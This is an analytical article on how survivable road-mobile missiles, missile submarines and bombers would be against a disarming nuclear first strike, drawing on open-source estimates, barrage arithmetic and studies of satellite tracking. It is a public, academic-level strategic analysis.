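# Survivability of mobile and sea-based nuclear forces against a disarming first strike

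## What a disarming first strike would have to achieve

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that it cannot do serious damage in retaliation. No state has carried one out against a nuclear-armed opponent, but the fear of one has shaped nuclear arsenals since the Cold War. In *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) write that the wish for a secure means of retaliation is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states keep modernising their weapons. Much of this modernisation goes into missiles on trucks and in submarines, and into bombers that can scatter. Analysts disagree about how safe these weapons remain, and about whether artificial intelligence could speed up the search for them enough to matter.

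Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that support them, such as command posts and warhead stores, rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is counterforce on the largest scale. The victim's second-strike force consists of the weapons it can still use afterwards. A weapon's survivability is the likelihood that it escapes destruction and can still receive and carry out a launch order.

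Deterrence by retaliation rests on the likelihood that an attack will bring a devastating reply. If a first strike can prevent that reply, the threat of retaliation is empty. Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), gives three physical reasons why this is hard to do. Nuclear weapons are small, so their owners can hide them. Each one is so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may face catastrophe. And missiles are hard to stop in flight, so any that survive the strike will probably reach their targets. Destroying most of the enemy's tanks can be enough in an ordinary war, but a disarming strike that destroys only most of the enemy's nuclear weapons has failed.

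Retaliation requires a launch order as well as a surviving missile. A submarine that survives but never hears from its government cannot retaliate unless its captain already holds orders for that case. Russia keeps a regiment of missiles at Yurya that carry no nuclear warheads. Analysts believe the regiment's job is to transmit launch codes if other links fail, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. If so, a mobile launcher that survived a surprise attack would still need a surviving warhead and some way to bring the two together. An attacker might also target the command system, or count on missile defences to intercept a weakened retaliatory strike.

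### Hardening, hiding and moving

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), sort protective measures into hardening, concealment and redundancy, and they count movement as a form of concealment. Movement deserves separate treatment because, unlike hiding, it can protect a weapon the enemy has already found. The weapon can be somewhere else by the time a warhead lands.

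A missile silo is a shaft of concrete and steel in the ground. It cannot move, and it cannot be hidden, because it takes years to build and anyone with commercial satellite pictures can watch the work. Its survival depends on whether the enemy can set off a large enough explosion close enough to destroy it. The radius within which a warhead destroys a silo grows only with the cube root of the warhead's explosive yield, so halving the distance by which it typically misses helps the attacker as much as making it eight times more powerful.

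Silos have become more vulnerable as missiles have become more accurate. Press estimates that the median miss distance of the best American ballistic missiles fell from 183 metres in the mid-1980s to between 90 and 120 metres by 2010. He calculates that two Minuteman III warheads aimed at one Russian silo had about a 79 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. Submarine-launched missiles improved more. Lieber and Press estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They also argue that better sensors are making concealment less effective, but that claim is more disputed.

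Having many silos still provides some protection, because an attacker must use warheads against each one. At two warheads per silo, Russia would have to use 800 of its roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads to attack the 400 American silos.

### What the United States, Russia and China have

A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries a ballistic missile, raises it upright and fires it. Missile submarines, or SSBNs, are nuclear-powered boats that carry nuclear ballistic missiles and try to stay undetected on patrol. They are hard to detect from a distance because sea water blocks light and radar, and differences in temperature, salt and pressure bend sound. Bombers depend on getting away in time. Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, identifies three times when they are exposed: on the ground before take-off,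 over enemy territory, and whenever they have to land for fuel or repairs.

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, except for the figure for Russia's mobile launchers, which comes from *Current status*, an online tally of Russian strategic forces. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
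| Missiles they can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Of these, road-mobile | 0 | about 198 | 132 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Share of stockpile for submarine missiles | 51% | 21% | 12% |
| Deployed strategic warheads | about 1,670 | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
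| Share of those on submarines | 58% | 39% | not known |

The United States has no mobile land-based missiles and relies heavily on submarines. About two of its 14 boats are in long-term maintenance at any time, and the other 12 carry some 970 warheads, or about 80 each. Russia relies more evenly on mobile missiles and submarines. Its mobile and sea-based warheads make up a low share of its total stockpile partly because that total of 4,400 includes nearly 1,800 shorter-range weapons. *Current status* lists 544 Russian warheads at sea, while Kristensen and Korda estimate about 704.

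Most of China's intercontinental launchers are new silos, 320 of them in three desert fields. Many are still empty; the US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues list protecting China's ability to retaliate after a first strike among the likely motives for building the silos, along with prestige and getting past missile defences. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of around 4,000 kilometres that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Perhaps a third of these launchers have a nuclear role.

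All these counts cover the total force a country owns, only part of which is safe from attack on a given day. A submarine at its pier and a mobile launcher in its garage are both soft targets at known locations.

### The targeting cycle

To destroy something that hides or moves, such as a mobile launcher on a forest road, an attacker has to complete a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle. American forces call it "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess".

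To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must first find it. A person or sensor has to be looking in the right place while the launcher is in the open, which is difficult if a satellite passes only occasionally. At this stage, the sensor detects only a vehicle-sized object.

The attacker must then identify the object, which could be a launcher, a decoy, a fuel tanker or a timber lorry. The DF-26 makes this especially difficult because a launcher with a conventional missile may look the same as one with a nuclear missile. An attacker who cannot tell them apart would have to destroy 300 targets, including conventional forces, when only about 100 matter.

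After finding a launcher, the attacker has to track it, because it may drive off. That means either watching it continuously or checking on it often enough to pick up the same vehicle again. If the attacker loses track of the launcher, it has to start the search over.

Assigning a weapon to a target involves choosing a missile or aircraft that can reach it in time, working out an aim point and getting permission to fire. In a disarming strike, planners would have to do this for every target at the same time, because the first explosions would warn the forces not yet hit.

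The strike can fail if a missile malfunctions, misses, or hits a stretch of road that the launcher has already left.

Finally, the attacker has to assess the result to know whether to shoot again. Smoke, cloud or a well-made decoy can make that assessment wrong. A second shot may also come too late, because a launcher that survived the first has strong reason to fire before it arrives.

A disarming first strike works only if every step up to and including the strike succeeds in turn, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps, the overall chance is about 95 percent if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, but only about 77 percent if each succeeds 95 percent of the time.

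The early steps share a trade-off between missed targets and false alarms, which better equipment eases but does not remove. A detector measures something, such as the brightness of a radar echo or the strength of a sound, and raises an alert when the measurement passes a threshold. Real targets tend to score higher than clutter, but the two overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more faint targets and also lets through more clutter. Because clutter is so much more common than launchers, the added false alarms can far outnumber the added detections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region holds 100 launchers and 100,000 other large vehicles. A detector that flags 90 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other vehicles produces 90 correct reports and 1,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold until it flags 99 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles adds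 nine correct reports and 4,000 false alarms for the attacker to check. Catching more launchers with fewer false alarms requires a sensor or an algorithm that separates the two groups better, or a second, different source of information.

### The arithmetic of complete success

Suppose an attacker faces *n* weapons and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is *p*^*n*, which falls quickly as *n* grows. With *p* at 0.95 against 14 submarines, it is about 49 percent. With *p* at 0.99 against 100 mobile launchers, it is about 37 percent. An attacker who had to do both would succeed about 18 percent of the time, despite having at least a 95 percent chance of destroying each target.

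For a 90 percent chance of complete success, *p*, the probability of destroying each target, has to be about 0.9925 against the 14 submarines and 0.999 against the 100 launchers. If *p* is 0.95 against the submarines, an average of 0.7 boats would survive, and one American boat carries about 80 warheads.

Silos follow the same rule, except that the attacker knows where they are and can send more warheads. *Current status* lists 112 Russian missiles in silos. If two warheads have a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo, the figure Press gives, four or five silos should survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 percent. Press argues that attackers can now send three or more warheads at one silo, which used to be impractical because the first explosion would destroy the warheads behind it. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a third raises the chance of destroying a given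 silo to 99.2 percent and the chance of destroying all 112 to about 41 percent.

The assumption that each warhead succeeds or fails independently is often a poor one. Rodriguez cites a 2001 model by McKinzie and colleagues in which 720 warheads severely damaged all but 24 of Russia's 360 silos. Another 360 warheads severely damaged only seven more. If all the silos had been equally hard and each warhead's chance independent, about six silos would have escaped severe damage, rather than 17. Some silos were probably harder than others, so those that survived two warheads were also the most likely to survive a third.

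With submarines, dependence could instead strongly favor the attacker. If a new sensor had a 95 percent chance of working, and found every submarine if it worked and none if it didn't, each boat would still face a 95 percent chance of destruction. But the chance of destroying all 14 would be 95 percent, rather than the 49 percent that applies when the boats' fates are independent. In the other 5 percent of cases, the whole fleet would survive. The average number of survivors would be the same, but the defender would lose the outcomes in which only a few boats survive, which had provided most of its security. When successes are linked this closely, adding boats doesn't help, because a sensor that finds the first 14 would also find the fifteenth.

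Shared failures can also help the defender. A software fault, a jammed satellite link or a decoy that fools an analyst's algorithm may spoil the attack on every target at once. The risk of shared failure is also a reason to keep several kinds of weapon. A method for finding submarines doesn't help find missile trucks, so a country with both is less exposed to a single discovery than a country with twice as many of only one.

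An attacker would be guessing at the 95 percent in the example. Testing the sensor on a few boats in peacetime helps, but no trial would show how it performs against a whole fleet that has gone to sea expecting war.

### How much retaliation is enough

How worrying 49 percent is depends on what one thinks deterrence requires. Press divides the experts into optimists and pessimists. Optimists hold that a small chance of terrible retaliation will deter almost any rational leader. Press quotes the political scientist Avery Goldstein, who argues that a nuclear state need not convince an aggressor "that retaliation is certain, or even likely, only that it is possible". On this view, uncertainty deters the attacker, so even a quite vulnerable force can be an effective deterrent.

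Pessimists answer that deterrence has to hold even in the worst case, against an enemy who is desperate or enraged, or who expects to be attacked anyway and is choosing between bad options. They therefore want retaliation to be assured. They also think the threatened retaliation must be much larger than the destruction of a couple of cities, which optimists consider ample.

The gap between the standards is wide enough to explain much of the argument over survivability, because two people can read the same calculation correctly and still disagree about whether a force is safe. Suppose an attacker could destroy each of 14 submarines independently with probability 0.8. The chance of destroying them all would be about 4 percent, and an optimist would expect the 96 percent risk of nuclear retaliation to deter the attack. A defender who insists on being 99 percent sure that at least one boat survives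 would consider the force inadequate, since that standard requires the probability of losing each boat to be about 0.72 or lower.

Governments have mostly sided with the pessimists about their own weapons. Press counts China as the long-standing exception, since it was content with a vulnerable arsenal for years, but says that it too has now begun to build an assured force. His observation shows what governments want for themselves, but not that a less secure force would fail to deter. The optimists can fairly point out that China's small arsenal went unattacked for decades, though nobody knows how close anyone came to attacking it.

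### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has measured *p* for a disarming strike. No such strike has taken place, and a realistic rehearsal would need an opponent's real submarines and launchers, behaving as they would in a war. The people best placed to estimate it work for navies, missile forces and intelligence agencies, and they have strong reasons to keep quiet. A navy that can follow enemy submarines does not want the enemy to fix whatever gives the submarines away, and a navy that can't would rather leave the enemy unsure whether it can.

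Even *n* is uncertain. China has never published the size of its arsenal. Russia and the United States used to exchange figures on their deployed strategic forces under New START, but Russia stopped sharing its data before the treaty expired in February 2026. Outside analysts now work from satellite pictures, official statements and private conversations. Kristensen and colleagues, who produce the most widely used counts, warn that writers in this field tend to cite one another's estimates, which makes the estimates look better founded than they are, and that US military figures lean towards the worst case.

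Analysts reason from cases that resemble a disarming first strike in some respects. The hunt for Iraqi missile launchers in 1991 was a real search under fire, but the launchers carried conventional missiles and the terrain was open desert. A simulation can represent the right country and the right missiles, but its builders must supply the detection rates and reaction times, usually without public measurements.

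## How far launchers and bombers can move before warheads arrive

In the simplest calculations of survivability, the analyst assumes that the attacker knows where every launcher and bomber is at one moment, usually the moment of firing, and works out whether they can get far enough away before the warheads arrive. No real attacker is likely to know so much, but the assumption separates the effect of movement from that of avoiding detection.

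### Covering the area of uncertainty

Suppose a launcher drives at speed *v*, and time *t* passes between the attacker's last sighting of it and the explosion. In open country, the launcher could by then be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, called the area of uncertainty, which measures π(*vt*)². A warhead that disables vehicles out to radius *r* covers πr². A barrage, an attack that covers the whole area of uncertainty, therefore needs roughly (*vt*/*r*)² warheads.

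For example, a launcher moving at 60 km/h can get 14 km away in the 14 minutes before a missile arrives. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, dividing the area the launcher could be in by the area each warhead covers gives (14/3)², or about 22 warheads for one vehicle. But circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so even the most efficient pattern takes at least 26.

Because the whole expression is squared, the number of warheads needed quadruples if the launcher's speed or the delay doubles, or if the vehicle is toughened enough to halve the lethal radius. The accuracy that has made silos vulnerable matters little here, because each warhead covers a circle 6 km across and a miss of 100 metres barely shifts it. Many small warheads cover more ground than a few large ones of the same total yield, because the area exposed to a given strength of blast grows more slowly than the yield.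 Replacing one 800-kiloton warhead with eight of 100 kilotons doubles the area covered.

The delay *t* starts when the attacker last observes the target, which may be well before the missile launch. If the attacker needs another 16 minutes to analyse a satellite picture, choose aim points and give the order, the delay in the illustration rises from 14 minutes to 30 and the number of warheads from 22 to 100. Any tool that speeds up analysis and planning therefore reduces the number of warheads a barrage needs, even if the missile itself is unchanged.

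Roads help the attacker too, because a vehicle carrying an intercontinental missile can rarely drive far across fields or through forest. On a single road with no turnings, the launcher in the illustration could be anywhere along a 28 km line. Each warhead would cover 6 km of it, so five would be enough. Every junction adds another branch to cover. Where roads are very close together, the attacker has to cover the whole circle, and the number of warheads needed approaches that for open country.

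### Li's calculation for the DF-31

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, applied this reasoning to the DF-31, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 8,000 km that China was then developing. To establish which roads it could use, Li first scaled the vehicle from published photographs, assuming the standard Chinese width of 2.5 metres. He estimated that it was 18 metres long and weighed nearly 56 tonnes with its missile, about the most that Chinese regulations allowed on ordinary roads. Li inferred that China might have given up some range and explosive power to stay within the limits.

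Li assumed that China would have about twenty such missiles and no effective early warning for the next ten to fifteen years. American submarines would fire from 4,000 km away, and their missiles would take 14 minutes to arrive. China would have sent its launchers onto the road as a crisis worsened, before the American missiles were fired, and the launchers would keep moving until the warheads landed. Li considered the assumptions about flight time and movement generous to China, because a submarine could save a minute or two by coming closer and a stopped launcher would be easier to destroy.

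To estimate how much road the attacker would have to cover, Li divided China's 1.68 million km of standard road by its ten million square kilometres of territory, which gave an average of 0.17 km of road per square kilometre. A launcher moving at *v* km/h can travel 0.23*v* km in 14 minutes, and the length of road within that radius is the area of the circle multiplied by the road density. Li took the lethal radius of a 100-kiloton warhead against a mobile launcher to be 2.875 km, so each warhead covers 5.75 km of road. The attacker would therefore need 0.0049*v*² warheads per launcher.

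For places with very dense roads, he assumed that the attacker would cover the whole circle and counted only 2*r*² of useful area per warhead to allow for overlap. That gives 0.01*v*² warheads, about twice as many. The table shows his results per launcher, with totals for his assumed force of 20 and for the 132 road-mobile intercontinental launchers that Kristensen and Korda estimate China had in January 2026.

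| Launcher's speed | Warheads per launcher, average roads | Warheads per launcher, dense roads | Total for 20 launchers | Total for 132 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 | 40–80 | 264–528 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 | 160–320 | 1,056–2,112 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 | 800–1,600 | 5,280–10,560 |

The two lower speeds are the Chinese limits for the poorest class of standard road, in hilly and in flat country. Li thought 90 km/h technically challenging for a missile vehicle. If the launchers dispersed at that speed on dense roads, the attack would take 1,600 warheads, but the United States then had 1,632 of the 100-kiloton type on its submarines, as well as larger ones. He concluded that if the United States knew where all twenty launchers were when it fired, China could not count on even one surviving.

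Whether the attack is feasible depends heavily on how fast the launchers move. At 20 km/h, the United States would still have enough warheads. If China's 132 launchers moved at 40 km/h on average roads, it would need 1,056, more than the 970 or so now on American submarines. The 400 warheads on American land-based missiles could make up the difference, but they take longer to arrive, and fewer than 320 would be left for China's 343 other intercontinental launchers. The United States could also load more warheads onto its missiles. After New START expired, the Air Force said it was ready to add them to its land-based missiles if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* (2026).

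These totals could be too high or too low. Launchers that start from the same garrison have overlapping circles, and winding roads keep a launcher closer to its starting point than its speed suggests. Both reduce the number of warheads needed. But Li also assumed that every warhead would work perfectly and that the attacker would know where all the launchers were at the instant it fired, which lowers the totals. Adding a 16-minute delay to his case of 40 km/h on average roads raises the number of warheads needed per launcher from 8 to about 36.

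The launchers in Li's analysis could not fire their missiles before the attacking warheads arrived. In a Chinese exercise he cites, a crew took 27 minutes to prepare and launch a missile, nearly twice the warheads' flight time. His assumption that China would have no early warning may no longer hold. Gebara (2026), in Air Force testimony to Congress, describes a Chinese shift towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. A warning would help launchers still in their garages even if they did not fire. With ten minutes' notice and a speed of 40 km/h, a launcher could get almost 7 km away, and by Li's method the attacker would then need four to eight warheads to destroy it instead of one.

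### Tougher launchers and warheads that change course

In the 1980s the US Air Force planned its own mobile missile force. Its Hardened Mobile Launcher was to carry a small single-warhead missile and was meant to withstand blast that would crush or overturn an ordinary lorry. Hardening shrinks the radius within which a warhead can destroy the launcher, but it also adds weight, which slows the vehicle. Gearhart and Merrow (1986), in *Survivability of the Hardened Mobile Launcher*, report Air Force studies which found that a barrage would take about 14 one-megaton warheads per launcher. The Soviet Union would have needed 7,000 warheads to attack the planned 500 launchers, a number the planners considered unreasonably high.

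In their master's thesis, Gearhart and Merrow, two Air Force officers, were more interested in an attacker who could manage without a barrage. They imagined a missile whose warheads received new coordinates in flight and steered towards them. A satellite, or perhaps a spy, would report the launcher's new position to a command centre, which would pass it on. As far as they knew, nobody had such a system, but they thought someone might build one within the launcher's lifetime.

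A simulation tested a single launcher, moving at random, against one to 14 warheads. The time the attacker needed to get a new position for the launcher and redirect the warheads ranged from one to 30 minutes. The attacker's system was effective only when this time was very short, so the launcher was judged very survivable against the technology of the 1980s and the near future.

If warheads can change course in flight, the barrage formula uses the time since their last correction instead of the missile's full flight time. In the earlier illustration, a launcher moving at 60 km/h takes three minutes to drive the 3 km lethal radius. If the last position fix is less than three minutes old when the warhead explodes, one accurate warhead is enough. If the fix is ten minutes old, the launcher has gone 10 km and the attacker needs at least 11 warheads. A sensor that photographs the launcher every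 half hour would not help, however sharp its pictures.

### Moving in secret

Li proposed that China relocate a few missiles from time to time in peacetime and hide them at new sites, rather than rely on outrunning warheads. The crews could wait for cloud cover and choose routes that satellites could not easily see. To reduce the risk of an accident or theft on the road, the missiles would travel without their warheads, which would stay in safe storage and follow in small vehicles if needed.

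According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the missile force had practised starting its patrols only after a nuclear attack. The crews fitted warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. Li objected that by then the missiles would either have been destroyed or have no reason to move, and that the roads might be in poor condition. He also argued against waiting for a crisis, when the weather might be too clear to hide the missiles and the other side might mistake the movement for preparation to attack. He favoured moving them in peacetime, which would cause little alarm. China would not have to do this often, only enough to show that it could hide them.

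If launchers relocate secretly, the attacker has no known starting point from which to work out how far they could have moved. By Li's figures, the lethal areas of all 1,632 submarine warheads he counted would cover about 9,400 km of road if laid end to end, under 0.6 percent of the network. More warheads cannot make up for not knowing where to look, so the attacker's success depends on intelligence about where the launchers are.

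To remain able to strike, the attacker would have to follow each launcher from one hiding place to the next, or find it again afterwards. Li mentions spies, intercepted communications and pictures taken while a missile is out for maintenance, and examines at length whether radar satellites could follow the vehicles through cloud. But the scheme has a drawback for the defender too, because the warhead storage sites and the roads out of them become targets. Li concludes that neither country could be completely confident of a strategic advantage.

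### The bomber's head start

A bomber flies at least ten times as fast as a missile lorry drives, so in the same time it can reach an area at least a hundred times larger. However, it can't start escaping until it takes off. The distance it gains is its speed multiplied by the difference between its warning time and its reaction time. Warning time runs from when the alarm reaches the base until the first explosion. Reaction time is how long the crew takes to reach the aircraft, start the engines, taxi, and wait for the aircraft in front to take off.

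Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 14 minutes to arrive and the alarm reaches the base three minutes after launch, leaving the crews 11 minutes. If the first bomber takes off six minutes after the alarm and averages 600 km/h, it is 50 km away when the warheads explode. If the bombers leave at 30-second intervals, the ninth has only one minute in the air and gets 10 km away. If each warhead brings down any aircraft within 6 km, the attacker would need about 70 warheads to cover everything within 50 km of the base and be sure of destroying the first bomber. Covering everything within 10 km, to be sure of destroying the ninth, would take about three. Both numbers would be higher in practice because the areas covered by the warheads would have to overlap.

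If the missile's flight takes only seven minutes, the crews have four minutes to get airborne but need six, so every bomber is still on the ground and a single warhead on the base destroys them all. Bombers can therefore lose all their protection at once when they get less time, whereas a mobile launcher loses only some.

Bombers that have taken off can still be destroyed if the attacker can detonate warheads in the airspace around their base. *"GETAWAY," A Model for Parametric Studies* describes a model that calculates the blast, heat and radiation an aircraft near a nuclear explosion would have to survive in a surprise attack by submarine missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1981) pointed out that Soviet submarine missiles carrying several warheads each could saturate the bombers' escape routes far better than single-warhead missiles, if the submarines fired from close in. An attacker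 who knows that the bombers will all leave in roughly the same direction needs to attack only a small part of the surrounding airspace.

Submarines matter here because they can cut the warning time. A ballistic missile normally climbs far above the atmosphere. On a depressed trajectory it flies lower and flatter and arrives sooner, but is less accurate. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and former Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 km, and perhaps from 3,000 km. The flight would take about as long as the bombers needed to escape. Reaching the bases furthest inland might require a new, faster missile. The lost accuracy would matter against silos, so Gronlund and Wright thought that attacking hardened targets this way would also require manoeuvrable warheads. It would matter much less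 against aircraft parked in the open. Gronlund and Wright proposed limiting how low either side could fly its missiles in tests, since neither was likely to trust a trajectory it had never tried.

Submarine missiles fired from nearby would explode on the bomber bases perhaps a quarter of an hour before missiles from Russia or China could reach the American silos. The president would then know that the attack was real while the silo missiles could still be launched. If the attacker delayed the submarine missiles so that all the warheads landed together, the bombers would have the longer warning time of the missiles from Russia or China.

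Warning also depends on where the attack comes from. Davis (2026) told the US Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that China's DF-5C missile, unveiled in September 2025, may be able to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completes a full orbit. Such a warhead could approach from an unusual direction. If fewer sensors cover that direction, the bombers might have less time than the length of the flight suggests.

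### American bombers on and off alert

In the 1950s RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, warned that American bombers at their bases were easily damaged, relatively few and undefended, and that the military might not recognise an attack in time. The Air Force had three main ways to improve the bombers' chances, each affecting a different factor in whether they could escape.

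Ground alert cuts reaction time by housing crews close to bombers that are already fuelled, armed and parked near the runway. At Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, the bombers stood on angled concrete pads at the ends of the runway, which airmen called the "Christmas tree". Airborne alert removes the reaction time by keeping some bombers in the air at all times. B-52s flew these missions round the clock at the edge of Soviet airspace, according to EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Showdown*. Airborne alert is expensive in fuel, crews and wear, and it risks accidents with live weapons aboard. The Air Force gave up the routine flights in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland.

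Dispersal spreads bombers across more airfields, with fewer at each. This gives the attacker more bases to hit and lets the last bomber in each takeoff queue leave sooner. In 1981 the Congressional Research Service noted that B-52s depended partly on dispersal but that few airstrips had suitable runways and enough parking. Since 2020 the Air Force has practised using a wider range of bases and has shown that its bombers can land at civilian airfields.

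Unlike missiles, bombers can take off on an uncertain warning and be called back if it proves false. CSBA's *Sustaining the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, a set of slides from a Washington think tank, describes bombers as survivable once the Air Force has brought them to alert. Putting bombers on alert takes time, and an opponent can see it happening, which governments sometimes want as a signal of resolve.

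Round-the-clock ground alert ended with the Cold War in 1991. In October 2017, the Air Force was making preparations at Barksdale in case it was ordered to resume the alert. Reports such as Worthy News' *US Preparing to Put Nuclear Bombers Back on 24-Hour Alert* made its return seem imminent, but The War Zone's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert* explained that month that no order had been given.

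American bombers still do not carry nuclear weapons day to day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026). In 2023, a commission set up by Congress recommended that the Air Force prepare to keep some future bombers on continuous alert, but some Air Force officials have said this could strain manpower and bases. The Air Force is increasing the number of bomber bases that can store nuclear weapons and plans new storage facilities at five bases.

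In a surprise attack on an ordinary day, a few bombers might escape, but without nuclear weapons. Ground crews would need far longer than any missile's flight time to take the weapons out of storage and load them. Rodriguez guessed in 2019 that 60 to 100 percent of American air-based warheads would survive a first strike, reasoning that early warning would probably give pilots time to take off. That is plausible for bombers that have already spent some days on alert in a crisis, but much too high for a surprise attack, because the warheads would still be in their bunkers.

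Even in a crisis, the Air Force could not send up the whole fleet. Davis, who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, puts the B-52's availability at 53 percent, a ten-year high. In early 2026, only 46 of the Air Force's 76 B-52s could carry nuclear weapons. If the same rate applies to those, about 24 would be ready at any time. The command has said it could restore nuclear capability to the other 30, which the Air Force had modified to comply with New START, but that would not relieve the shortage of spare parts that grounds so many aircraft.

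All these calculations assume that the attack begins with a detectable missile launch. Drones released near a base might give no warning, and Ukraine used such drones against parked Russian bombers in 2025. Davis reports that drones made multiple incursions at five of his command's eight bases that year, and that the detection systems at Barksdale missed some of them.

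## Simulations of tracking mobile launchers from space

Calculations like Li's assume that the attacker knows where every launcher is. In reality, the attacker would have to find the launchers and keep following them. It could not wait until the day of the attack to start searching, because on any given day some launchers will be in tunnels or under trees. It would have to track the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, through darkness and bad weather. A grant proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that earlier writers underestimated the scale of this task, which involves a network of sensors and an entire missile force rather than one sensor and one vehicle.

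A mobile launcher is easiest to detect for the first time at its garrison. The attacker knows where the garrison is, and a very long vehicle driving out is probably a launcher or part of its convoy. The vehicle becomes harder to identify once it joins ordinary traffic. In a report by The World (2019) on satellite pictures of North Korea, an analyst says that one shape "could also be four trucks really close together", and that at least two or three people check each image.

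After every gap in observation, the attacker must also work out which of the vehicles now in view is the launcher it was following. A lorry at 40 km/h travels about 110 metres in ten seconds, so there is rarely any doubt after a gap that short. After half an hour it could be anywhere within 20 km, and the attacker would have to distinguish it from every other lorry in that area.

If the attacker identifies the right vehicle 99 percent of the time after a half-hour gap, its chance of following a launcher through a day's 48 gaps without a mistake is 62 percent. If it were tracking 100 launchers, it would lose an average of 38 at some point during the day. It would find some of them again at known bases, but it needs to know where all of them are at the same moment.

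### Cameras and radars

Optical satellites take sharp photographs that are fairly easy to interpret. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) give the resolution of the commercial SkySat satellites as half a metre, which makes an 18-metre launcher about 36 pixels long and five wide. The same company's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but at a resolution of 4 metres, which reduces the launcher to a row of four or five pixels.

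Photographs need daylight and a mostly clear sky, which together occur about 30 percent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible at once for only 64 of 8,760 hours. The 21 SkySats also pass over a given target only about six times a day, so a launcher moving at 40 km/h could drive 160 km in the four hours between passes. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten nuclear forces, because of darkness and clouds.

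Radar works in the dark and through cloud, although heavy rain or snow can degrade the picture. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. Its antenna is too short to produce a sharp image from hundreds of kilometres up, so a computer combines the echoes from a stretch of the orbit as if a much longer antenna had collected them. This is called synthetic aperture radar, or SAR. The processing treats the scene as still, so a moving vehicle tends to appear smeared or in the wrong place.

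An imaging radar also covers less area when it images in finer detail. *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007), a Congressional Budget Office study of designs for a planned American constellation, estimates that nine satellites could image 606,000 square kilometres a day around North Korea at a resolution of 1 metre, about five times the country's area. At 0.1 metres, which would help to tell a launcher from a similar lorry, they could image only 5,510 square kilometres a day, less than a twentieth of the country's area.

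Moving-target radar, or GMTI (ground moving target indication), detects motion instead of shape. The echo from an approaching or receding vehicle comes back at a slightly different frequency from the echo of the ground around it. But the ground itself is moving at about 24,000 km/h relative to the satellite, and software has to remove its echo while keeping the vehicle's. The Congressional Budget Office judged that a radar with a 40-square-metre antenna would need nearly perfect software to detect anything slower than about 32 km/h. A larger antenna makes this easier. Clever processing can also help, and with it Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at 8 km/h.

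Moving-target radar cannot detect a parked vehicle and has trouble with one driving across the beam, because neither changes the frequency of the echo much. It also shows little more than a dot on a map, which could be a launcher or a tanker truck. An attacker would therefore have to combine it with imaging radar, tracking the vehicle while it moves and taking an image when it stops.

Satellite cameras and radar cannot see into tunnels, and a steep hillside can block their view of a valley unless the satellite is high overhead. North Korea takes advantage of both. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, most of its missile bases are in mountains, often in narrow dead-end valleys, and almost all have underground facilities that house the launchers. A satellite can watch the entrances only while it passes over.

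### Why a few satellites leave gaps

In the Congressional Budget Office's designs, the satellites orbit at 1,000 km, circle the Earth every 105 minutes and have North Korea in range for about five minutes on an average pass. Twenty-one satellites in a single orbit could therefore cover the country continuously, but only for part of the day, because the Earth turns beneath the orbit. All-day coverage requires several such rings of satellites. Satellites in higher orbits keep a place in view for longer, but a radar at 10,000 km would need a hundred times the power or antenna area to search as fast as one at 1,000 km.

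The table shows the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of how its smallest and largest constellations would perform over North Korea, both with 40-square-metre antennas. The waiting times run from the request until a satellite is in position, and exclude the time needed to process and send the image.

| | 5 satellites | 21 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for an image at 1 metre | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
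| Average wait for an image at 0.1 metres | 71 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Share of the time a vehicle at 18 km/h is detectable, cautious assumption about software | 1% | 7% |
| Same, vehicle at 36 km/h | 12% | 43% |
| Same, either speed, ideal software | 17% | 64% |
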